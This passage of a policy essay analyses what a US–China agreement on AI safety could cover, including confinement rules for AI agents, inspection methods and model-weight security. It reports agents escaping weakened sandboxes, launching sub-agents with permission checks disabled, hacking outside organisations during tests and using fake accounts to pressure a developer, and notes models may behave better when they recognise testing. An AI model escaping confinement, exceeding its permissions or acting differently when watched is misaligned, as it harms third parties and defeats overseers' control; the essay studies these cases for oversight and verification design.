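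Katzke and Futerman also claim that the worse a race would be compared with cooperation, the less certainty each state needs. In the model above, this is true of dangers from a state's own project, which raise b, but not of dangers from the rival's project, which raise only d. Their conclusion is therefore weakest for leaders who fear the other side's AI but trust their own. A president who is confident that American engineers have the technology under control has a low b, and in that case inspections need to be backed by penalties. Evidence that a country's own models misbehave might help an agreement more than evidence that the rival's do.

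### Locks for a rival's warheads

In the early 1960s, American officials shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea behind permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They did so because a rogue Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons, drawn from Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, why rival governments could share information about locks on nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A lock built deep into a warhead would have been much harder to explain without describing the warhead.

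The United States was less willing to share the locks with China and Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), circumstances tended to favour sharing with them too, but American experts had not built up the contacts with their counterparts there that they had with Soviet ones. American policymakers also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk and so make d negative in the model.

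RAND sees the same danger in AI, and compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. If Chinese commanders trusted their AI more, they might put it into weapons they would otherwise have kept it out of. The value of d therefore depends on both the accidents a safeguard prevents and the strength it adds to the rival. Preventing accidents surely matters more when the safeguard is against an AI that could escape and spread worldwide, but it may not when the safeguard only makes a targeting system more reliable.

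This is a better argument against giving safeguards away than against confirming them. If China already has a working off switch, it becomes no stronger when an American inspector confirms that the switch works.

### When civil and military uses look alike

Even a limit that both states want may be impossible to police. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined efforts to control 24 kinds of armament technology and found that two features mattered most. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civil ones, because inspectors need much more access when they can't. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because if they use it everywhere, each inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were both hard to tell apart in this way and widely used, such as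 drones and cyber weapons.

The history of missile limits shows how much agreement between rivals can depend on the technology. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while larger space rockets still left from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, so the Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

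Spacecraft, by contrast, were hard to tell apart from weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage one. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans had no good way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Nuclear power is an intermediate case. A plant that enriches fuel for reactors can also enrich uranium for bombs, but few other industries or military units depend on such plants, so states could let inspectors into them without exposing much else.

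General-purpose AI looks more like satellites than like nuclear power, because a model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army, and both use AI for almost everything. Katzke and Futerman accept this and expect arms control to fail for AI in general. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Their argument was more convincing in 2024. They conceded that smaller or scattered training runs would weaken it, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less computing than the best-known legal threshold.

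Safety properties can avoid part of this problem. If a rule requires every advanced model to have an off switch, inspectors don't have to work out whether a given model is civil or military. If governments exempt their armed forces, inspectors have to make that distinction again, since a state could hide a model from inspection by calling it military. Without the exemption, inspectors would have to visit the places each state most wants to hide.

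### Human control of military decisions

The two understandings between American and Chinese presidents on military AI are useful test cases. The November 2024 understanding, on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, is mostly about accidents. A machine that launched missiles by mistake would be a disaster for the country that owned it, so b is enormous. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see some military value in automatic retaliation, but it would be taking a terrible risk. The promise therefore doesn't need inspections, which neither government is likely to allow in its launch system.

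Bucknall and colleagues describe the 2024 understanding more broadly, as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. This would be a bigger concession, because command and control includes the systems that warn of an attack and carry messages to commanders, where AI might help a state react faster. A president could make the final decision personally and still rely entirely on an AI warning that missiles were on the way.

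The November 2026 understanding is harder to classify because its meaning is unclear. In the interview AsiaOne reports, Bessent gave several versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that no major operation should be launched without a human. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

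The last version hardly limits an army's power, because once a general approves the start of an offensive, thousands of drones may choose their own targets. It guards against a war that nobody ordered, which both countries should want. The first version would require a person to take part in every decision to fire. That would be a real limit on power, with a high c₁ and a modest b, because an army that followed the rule when its rival did not could lose to the faster side. Bessent's statement that the agreement has nothing to do with competition is true if a person only has to approve the start of a major operation, but it would be false if a person had to take part in every decision to fire.

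### Inspecting for the absence of AI

In *AI Verification*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a way to check, without reading all of a weapon's software, that the weapon leaves the decision to a person. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, sensors, fuel and firing. The two sides would agree to open a few subsystems to inspectors, called verification zones, and keep the rest closed as quarantine zones. Inspectors would assume that the closed subsystems contain AI.

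For a drone that must not fire on its own, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The owner opens the subsystem that releases weapons and keeps the others closed.
2. Inspectors check that it contains no AI.
3. They trace where its orders can come from. If any can come from a closed zone, they must assume that AI could give the order to fire.
4. If every order to fire comes through an open zone from a human operator, the drone passes.

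A short piece of software between the zones, called a checkpoint, could let a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but block any order to fire. Inspectors could then concentrate on the checkpoint, which should be simple enough to understand. After the visit, they could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the inspected code, much like the commitments proposed for data centres, and compare it with a later one to see whether the code had changed.

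It is a clever way to limit what inspectors see, but engineers have not built today's weapons this way, and Mittelsteadt expects that states would have to phase the design in as they replaced old systems. Opening a subsystem might also help a rival hack it. The fingerprint is useful only if inspectors can return or a trusted device keeps reporting from inside the drone. Otherwise the owner could load new software soon after the inspectors left, and an army with thousands of drones would need to change only the ones it was about to use.

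The method also can't show that the person is making the decision. If an operator has four seconds to approve each target an AI suggests, the inspectors will still be satisfied, since the order comes from a human source. Inspectors could use the zones to confirm that a person pressed the button, which might be enough for an agreement against accidental war but would help much less with one meant to slow down the fighting.

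### What rivals can study together

States can also share safety research, and they again have to ask who gains. Bucknall and colleagues compare four risks to a state across four areas of research. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful.

Verification methods are fairly safe for rivals to work on together. For example, a technique for proving how much computing a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. The main dangers are that engineers might learn too much about each other's chips, or that one side might hide a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe because they mostly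 record what both sides already know, though governments may still try to bend a standard in favour of their own companies.

The other two areas, shared infrastructure and methods of evaluation, are riskier. Computers that two states buy together for safety research can also train dangerous models. The techniques that testers use to draw out a model's abilities can also make the model more useful. For example, asking models to "think step by step" improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for weapons knowledge can expose secrets about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is harder in these areas, not that states should avoid them.

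RAND is more cautious and would mostly keep to non-technical topics, such as how to report incidents, where it thinks Americans could learn from China's experience. It notes that research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

The caution makes sense for methods that involve the model itself, but less so for verification, which is highly technical but teaches people how to prove a claim rather than how to build an AI. Verification is also the area where working alone is least useful, since neither side would trust the other's devices.

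### Sorting the candidates

The two questions roughly order the proposed properties. The table covers only motives, and a property can serve both countries but still be too vague to write down or too secret to check.

| Property | Protects a country from its own AI? | Protects it from the rival's? | What an agreement would probably need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay within the bounds their developers set | Yes | Yes | Confirmation |
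| The operator can stop every copy | Yes | Yes | Confirmation |
| Models don't copy themselves without permission | Yes | Yes | Confirmation |
| AI doesn't improve AI without approval | Yes, but obeying alone could be very costly | Yes | Confirmation, and penalties if leaders think the winner takes all |
| AI doesn't help terrorists with mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Yes | Little for cheap safeguards, more where the rule would restrict open weights |
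| Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Little, since each state wants this anyway |
| A human takes part in every decision to fire | Partly | Yes | Confirmation and penalties |
| Models can't carry out cyberattacks | Partly | Yes | Confirmation and penalties |

Offensive cyber capability is the hardest to classify. The United States and China would each be safer if the other's models couldn't break into power grids, but both have intelligence services that want models that can. A ban on the ability would therefore limit each state's power. Inspectors would also struggle to police it, because the skill is hard to separate from defence. Finding a flaw so that a company can fix it involves most of the work of an attack.

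The two governments do seem to share some interests here. Neither wants its own AI agents to attack a company without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Both would also prefer that criminals not use AI to shut down hospitals, though a government may be slow to act against gangs that only rob foreigners. A narrow rule could forbid agents from attacking a computer system without an order from a responsible person, and require developers to keep records of who gave each order.

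Such a rule would not restrict state hacking, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to abuse, because a government could call an attack it had ordered an accident. If a government's AI agents really had escaped, it might not be believed. Logs could settle the question, but even an innocent government might refuse to hand them over because they would also reveal what its spies had been doing.

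## Confinement: what it means when AI agents act on the open internet

The United States and China both have reasons to want each other's AI agents to stay within bounds, but an agreement would have to define those bounds. The obvious rule, that a model must stay on its developer's infrastructure, would have covered a good deal of the danger when models only answered questions. It covers much less now that an agent can open accounts, rent computers and give orders to other software while its model stays on that infrastructure.

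### A problem from 1973

Computer scientists have worked on confinement for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how someone could run another person's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. A program that leaks data usually leaves no evidence, unlike one that does its job badly and produces wrong answers.

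Total isolation, in which a program can call no other program, would solve the problem. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. A program could hide a message in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the computer so that an accomplice could read the message from the slowdowns. Lampson counted the bill as a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry information. He used the term "covert channels" for paths that are not meant to, such as the slowdowns. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel of either kind in even a moderately complex system.

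He proposed a more practical rule, which he called transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the confinement must cover that program too. He also noted that confinement constrains how a program runs and is not a quality of the program itself. This is encouraging for rival states, since inspectors could check the arrangements around a model without predicting its behaviour.

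Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that the ordinary channels were easy to close but that closing the covert ones would slow computers unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much could leak.

Limiting how much unexamined data can leave a data centre protects an AI model's weights far better than it restrains the model's actions. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a million bits a second, smuggling them out would take about three months. Sending a 1,000-character instruction to a computer elsewhere would take less than a hundredth of a second.

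### Three versions of the rule

"The model stays on its developer's infrastructure" could mean at least three things, each stricter than the last:

1. Weight confinement: the weights stay on machines that the developer has declared.
2. Copy confinement: every running copy of the agent stays on those machines too.
3. Action confinement: in addition, everything the agent does goes through accounts and channels that the developer controls and logs.

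Copy confinement adds a restriction beyond weight confinement, because an agent needs more than the model's weights to run. It also needs a program, often called a harness, that passes text to the model and carries out the commands the model writes in reply. A developer can keep the weights in its data centre while the harness runs on a customer's laptop, which weight confinement permits but copy confinement doesn't.

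Suppose an agent that runs entirely inside a declared data centre is falling behind on a long research task. It rents a server from a cloud company, installs an open-weight model there and tells it to carry on. The agent's own weights haven't moved, so weight confinement holds. Its harness hasn't moved either, and the model on the rented server is somebody else's, so copy confinement also holds. Yet the work now continues on a machine the developer may not know about, and would go on even if the developer switched off the original agent.

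The agent has breached only action confinement, and when it did so depends on how it rented the server. If it opened its own account with the cloud company, it broke the rule at that point. If it used the developer's account over a logged connection, the rental was allowed, and the breach came when the second model began to act through unlogged channels. The developer could object that those were another model's actions, so the rule needs Lampson's transitivity, under which whatever an agent sets to work counts as part of the agent.

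| Event | Weight confinement | Copy confinement | Action confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sets up an open-weight model on a rented server | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| An agent inside its data centre uses stolen passwords to enter a company's network | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| A customer runs the harness on a laptop | Holds | Fails | Fails, unless the rule makes an exception |
| A developer publishes the weights | Fails | Fails once someone runs them | Fails once someone runs them |

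### Clouds, customers and sub-agents

Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, which makes "declared machines" harder to identify. A cloud company sells capacity by region, meaning a group of data centres in one area. It may move a job between machines without telling the customer, so a list of individual machines could be out of date within hours. A list of regions would last longer, but thousands of unrelated businesses use the same buildings, so an inspector couldn't treat an unfamiliar job as a sign of cheating. Inspectors would need the cloud company's records and, if the region were in a third country, that country's permission.

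A customer such as a bank or a ministry may want to run a model on its own servers so that its data stays in-house. The developer could declare those servers, but it might then have to declare thousands of sites, each belonging to someone who never agreed to foreign inspections.

The harness on a laptop is easier to handle, despite its poor result in the table, because the model produces every command as text in the data centre, where the developer can log it before the laptop carries it out. The accounts are harder to handle because an agent that books a flight for someone uses that person's email and bank card, which the developer doesn't and shouldn't control. A workable rule would have to accept accounts that a customer has lent to the agent for the task.

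Agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. A sub-agent that runs in the same data centre under the same restrictions does not weaken confinement. But Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model, in trying to finish a user's task, very occasionally launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. This was one of a group of behaviours that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. At that rate, a billion responses could still include tens of thousands of such cases.

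Ordinary programs raise the same issue. An agent can write a script that runs every night for years after the agent has stopped. Under a strict transitivity rule, much of the software that AI now writes for businesses would count as an agent's continuing action. The rule therefore needs a point where the agent's responsibility ends, perhaps when a named person accepts the work.

### How often agents reach outside

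Developers usually confine an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in sandboxes that the company had deliberately weakened, with something outside each sandbox that would have helped the model finish. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency, but never told the model to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use what was outside. A second, stronger sandbox around the first protected real systems.

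The newest models did far better than those from a few months earlier. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Two weeks later, O'Rahilly and Kaviani published different figures, with misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

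The two sets of figures probably count different things. The later set covers only cases in which a model used something from outside without reasonable authorisation. Even the newest models tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, counting every attempt regardless of what the model did next. The breakout rate could therefore be about 1%, 3% or 25%, depending on what is counted. Two governments that agreed on a maximum rate but not on what to count would soon be arguing about it. Under a literal reading of action confinement, every successful attempt to reach outside would count.

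According to 杨, Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models improved, though it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped. Some of the improvement could also come from models recognising that they were being tested, as AISI's results for Mythos 5.2 suggest.

The operator's choices also made a large difference. When the instructions described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%, to roughly 2% or less in the newest models. Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and had a separate check examine each command before it ran. With all these measures together, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. A rival who tested only the model would therefore learn little about how well a company confines it.

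These figures are not real-world rates, because the scenarios were designed to be tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The figures are still good evidence that how readily a model crosses a boundary can rise or fall quickly from one version to the next.

Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. They observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round restrictions that nobody thought to write down. They set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, an approach that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) praised for its unusually thorough documentation. A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, however inventive the model is. This resembles action confinement and has the advantage that an inspector could check where the passwords are.

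### The escapes of 2026

The year's incidents mostly involved agents acting on other people's computers, which they can do without their model weights being moved. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that they escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that they entered customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services. Fortune (2026) called the episode the first significant autonomous AI hack.

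Hugging Face noticed the attack and published an account of it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. On 21 July, according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI acknowledged that it was behind the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have spent those five days trying to decide whether the American government was attacking them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, guardrails the company already used in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A confinement rule that applied only to released products would not have covered this case.

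Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. It later found a fourth, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything. The fourth incident happened in January but came to light only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

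Agents can also do harm through a connection that their operator meant them to have. AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Weight and copy confinement would have missed all nine. Action confinement would have caught the fake accounts that Mythos 5 used to pressure a software developer, because neither AISI nor Anthropic controlled those accounts, but it would not have caught harm done through a properly logged account.

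Other models may be less prone to this. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of AISI's 122 test runs. If the 122 runs include the 43 with Mythos 5, all the other models together accounted for one case in 79 runs.

Operators can be slow to react to an escape in progress. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. Two and a half hours is plenty of time to rent a server and leave another model running on it.

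All of these accounts come from American companies, a British institute or people writing about them. Chinese agents may escape just as often without it being reported, since a developer that never searches its logs won't find escapes to disclose. An agreement that punished every reported escape would give developers a reason not to search.

### What to do about published weights

Publishing a model's weights breaches weight confinement as soon as a stranger downloads them. Open-weight release is the main strategy of Chinese developers. The French company Mistral also publishes weights, and Amazon released one open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A confinement rule would have to ban open-weight release, exempt it, or ban it only above some level of capability.

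Supporters of a ban can point to the agent on the rented server, which did not need to smuggle out its own weights because anyone could download a capable model. Confining unpublished models helps less as published ones improve. Leading Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, so an American agent that handed its work to one would lose some skill, but not much.

Chinese negotiators would probably reply that a ban would hurt China far more than the United States. Most leading American companies already keep their weights private and would give up little, while Chinese companies would lose their way of winning customers abroad. A ban also could not recall models that people have already downloaded. It might hurt defenders too. Willison argues that the Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

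An exemption for published models would be the easiest version for China to accept, and Mistral would presumably prefer it too. Supporters could argue that confinement is about losing control of a model by accident, while publishing one is deliberate. The United States would object that a state could escape the rule by publishing. An operator that couldn't contain a dangerous model could legally release it, which would be the worst option available. American companies would also have to admit inspectors to protect their weights, while their Chinese competitors were free to give theirs away.

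A capability level would leave most current releases alone and confine only models that could do serious damage. This is the most defensible option, but it would burden Chinese developers more than American ones. American closed models would usually reach the level first, but their owners weren't going to publish them anyway. Chinese developers would reach it some months later and have to change how they do business. Dong's complaint that American institutions use safety thresholds as industrial policy would be hard to answer if Americans alone had chosen the level.

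Someone would also have to measure the model before its release, with a margin for what users could add through further training. Training compute would be a poor substitute, as Anthropic's disclosure about its recent models suggests. Both governments would more easily accept a level defined by particular dangers, such as the ability to run a long cyberattack without help, than one defined by general intelligence.

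### A sample clause

A clause that tried to deal with all this might read:

1. *A covered agent is an agent that runs on a model above capability level L. It may act on outside computers only through connections that its operator controls, and only with accounts that its operator controls or that a customer has lent it for the task. The operator logs every such action.*
2. *If a covered agent starts, hires or instructs another AI system or program, paragraph 1 also applies to that system or program until a named person accepts responsibility for it.*
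3. *Developers keep the weights of models above level L in declared facilities. They may publish the weights of other models.*
4. *If a covered agent breaches paragraph 1 and reaches someone else's computer, its government informs the other government within 72 hours of the discovery, even if the breach happened during a test.*

The second paragraph covers the rented server. The agent's use of an open-weight model is a breach even if publishing that model was legal. A harness on a customer's laptop is acceptable as long as the operator logs the commands.

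A rival could partly check the operator's logs from outside by recording contacts that the operator's agents made with websites and servers the rival could observe, then asking to see the matching log entries. If the rival chose 300 of these contacts and found them all in the log, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such contacts were missing, provided the operator couldn't tell which ones it would ask about. Devices on the data centre's cables could do the same for connections that the rival couldn't observe.

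Neither method is much use against a single escape. If a company's agents take 10 million outside actions in a month and one of them is renting a secret server, inspectors who read 3,000 random entries have a 0.03% chance of seeing it. Reading everything is hardly possible without AI. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 2.3 million for every real incident, and the company used Claude to review them more closely. Chinese inspectors would be reluctant to rely on an American model's reading of American logs, and American companies would be at least as reluctant to let a Chinese model read them, since the logs contain customers' private business.

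A rival's worry about confinement is mainly carelessness, since an operator has little to gain from letting its agents escape. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on whether the operator would notice an escape. With the host government's consent, they could stage harmless escapes at unannounced times and measure how long the operator took to detect and stop each one. If it caught all of 60 staged escapes, inspectors could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 5% of similar ones. They would still have to make sure that the operator didn't assign its best staff to the drills or recognise the test agents.

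The most useful evidence would therefore come from a trial at one American and one Chinese company, with each country's engineers staging escapes at the other's company. Some escapes should involve sub-agents and rented servers, because simpler rules miss those cases. The clause would look workable if both companies caught nearly all the escapes within minutes, and if logging did not break many of their customers' ordinary tasks or expose their data. It would look unworkable if the companies did well in drills but outsiders kept discovering the real escapes first, as Hugging Face did in July.

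## Do rivals want each other's model weights to be secure?

Keeping an AI agent inside its developer's systems does little good if a thief can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere. A terrorist group with a stolen Chinese model would threaten Americans about as much as one with a stolen American model, so each government has a reason to want the other's data centres to be secure. But each also employs spies who would like to breach that security.

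### Why a state might prefer weak locks

The most obvious gain from a rival's weak security is the chance to steal its model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so.

Spying also gives a state warning of its rival's progress. If American intelligence can see into a Chinese laboratory, Washington may learn that a project is much more or much less advanced than it thought. Access to the weights may also let a state sabotage the model by corrupting them.

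The main drawback of a rival's weak security is that a flaw that lets in American spies can also let in anyone else who finds it, including criminals, terrorists and third countries. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, according to figures that RAND cites, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want it to have a frontier model.

A state that fears theft may also hide the rest of its AI work, moving research to secret sites and refusing inspections it would otherwise have tolerated. Its rival would then have less warning and more reason to assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles, and in their 1972 arms agreements they promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Each accepted some spying in return for fewer surprises. A state could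 likewise secure its model weights while leaving its data centres visible to rivals.

Most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight, as multipliercg notes in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, so American spies don't need to steal them, but China would have to steal the leading American ones. If both countries tightened security equally, Chinese intelligence would probably lose more, unless China has much stronger models that it hasn't released.

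### From amateurs to the best state services

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Ordinary commercial security |
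| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four layers |
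| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best state services | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight layers |

SL4 addresses operations that the best intelligence services can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 addresses the handful they care about most. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop. A group has since written a first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which may help, but only once companies implement it.

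Outsiders can't place today's developers on this scale with much confidence. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said that none of this was public.

Anthropic applies its own standard, ASL-3, to its models. Under it, the company tries to stop most thieves, including criminal gangs and most insiders, but doesn't claim to stop a state that singles it out. This is fairly close to SL3. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends a higher level, SL4, for the industry as a whole. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic also writes that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including against theft and sabotage.

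OpenAI tightened its security in August while developing GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The new measures included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These steps are sensible, but a Chinese official could not tell from a list of measures which attackers they would stop.

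### A standard that stops gangs but not spies

Rivals probably want each other's weights to be secure against everyone except themselves. A shared standard at about SL3 could accommodate this. Both governments would require it for any model above an agreed level of danger, and both could expect their own intelligence services to get past it.

RAND's analysis gives the idea some support. Of the 38 methods of theft, eight were probably feasible only for capable states, so a company could block the methods that gangs use and still be vulnerable to a government. But RAND's categories are points on a continuum, and its experts disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best state services. If the first group is right, the standard would also keep out the governments that hoped to get past it.

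A security standard that Chinese and American intelligence services could beat would probably also fail to keep out Russia's, and perhaps North Korea's. Washington and Beijing would have to accept that risk to remain able to steal each other's weights.

AI makes it harder for states to stay ahead of gangs at hacking. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* concludes from misuse of the company's own models that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individual attackers. This matters more than a general fall in the cost of hacking, as some invented figures illustrate.

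Suppose that stealing a certain model takes $50 million of expert work, and that the richest gang can spend $5 million and a state up to $500 million. The defences stop the gang but not the state, as would any defences that made the theft cost between $5 million and $500 million, a 100-fold range. Now suppose that AI cuts the gang's costs by 99% but the state's by only 90%, because the state already had good tools. The theft would then cost the gang $500,000 and the state $5 million. The company would have to make the theft more than 10 times harder to keep the gang out, but if it became more than 100 times harder, the state would give up too. The range of defences that stop only the gang has shrunk from 100-fold to 10-fold. If AI had cut both sides' costs by the same percentage, the range would still be 100-fold, though the company would still have to strengthen its defences.

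### Twelve break-ins out of 12

On 1 December, Britain's AISI published the best recent evidence of how cheap skilled hacking has become. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A model must break into the network without human help. The range's builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, left no deliberate way in.

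OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is at least about 78%. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

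The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team monitoring it, and that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started with roughly the access of an intruder who had already broken into the network. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, so there was less to search, although it had no real users to trick.

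A system protecting weights at SL3 would have staff looking for intruders, and the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided them. It is therefore not evidence that a criminal can now steal a frontier model for $168. But both Astra models did original security research to get in, building tools and testing hypotheses, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A gang would once have struggled to hire people with such skills.

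Some targets remain hard for AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Criminals also don't yet seem to be using AI in especially clever ways. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Many used cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers.

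When gangs will get something like Astra without its safeguards depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do, a standard written today could be out of date within a year. The median cost of breaking into the cyber range fell by a factor of about 2.6 between the two Astra versions. In the invented example, if only the gang's costs changed, three more falls of that size would close the remaining range.

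A fixed list of SL3 measures therefore won't work for long as a way to stop gangs but not states. A standard that testers updated every few months might, but mostly by closing the software routes to both. States would then have to rely on methods that AI does less to make easier, such as recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. Intelligence services might accept that. The agreement could also set a minimum level of security without a maximum, since each state already has good reason to protect its own weights from the other.

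### Copying a model through its answers

Most of the recent public dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect but can gain much of the original's skill.

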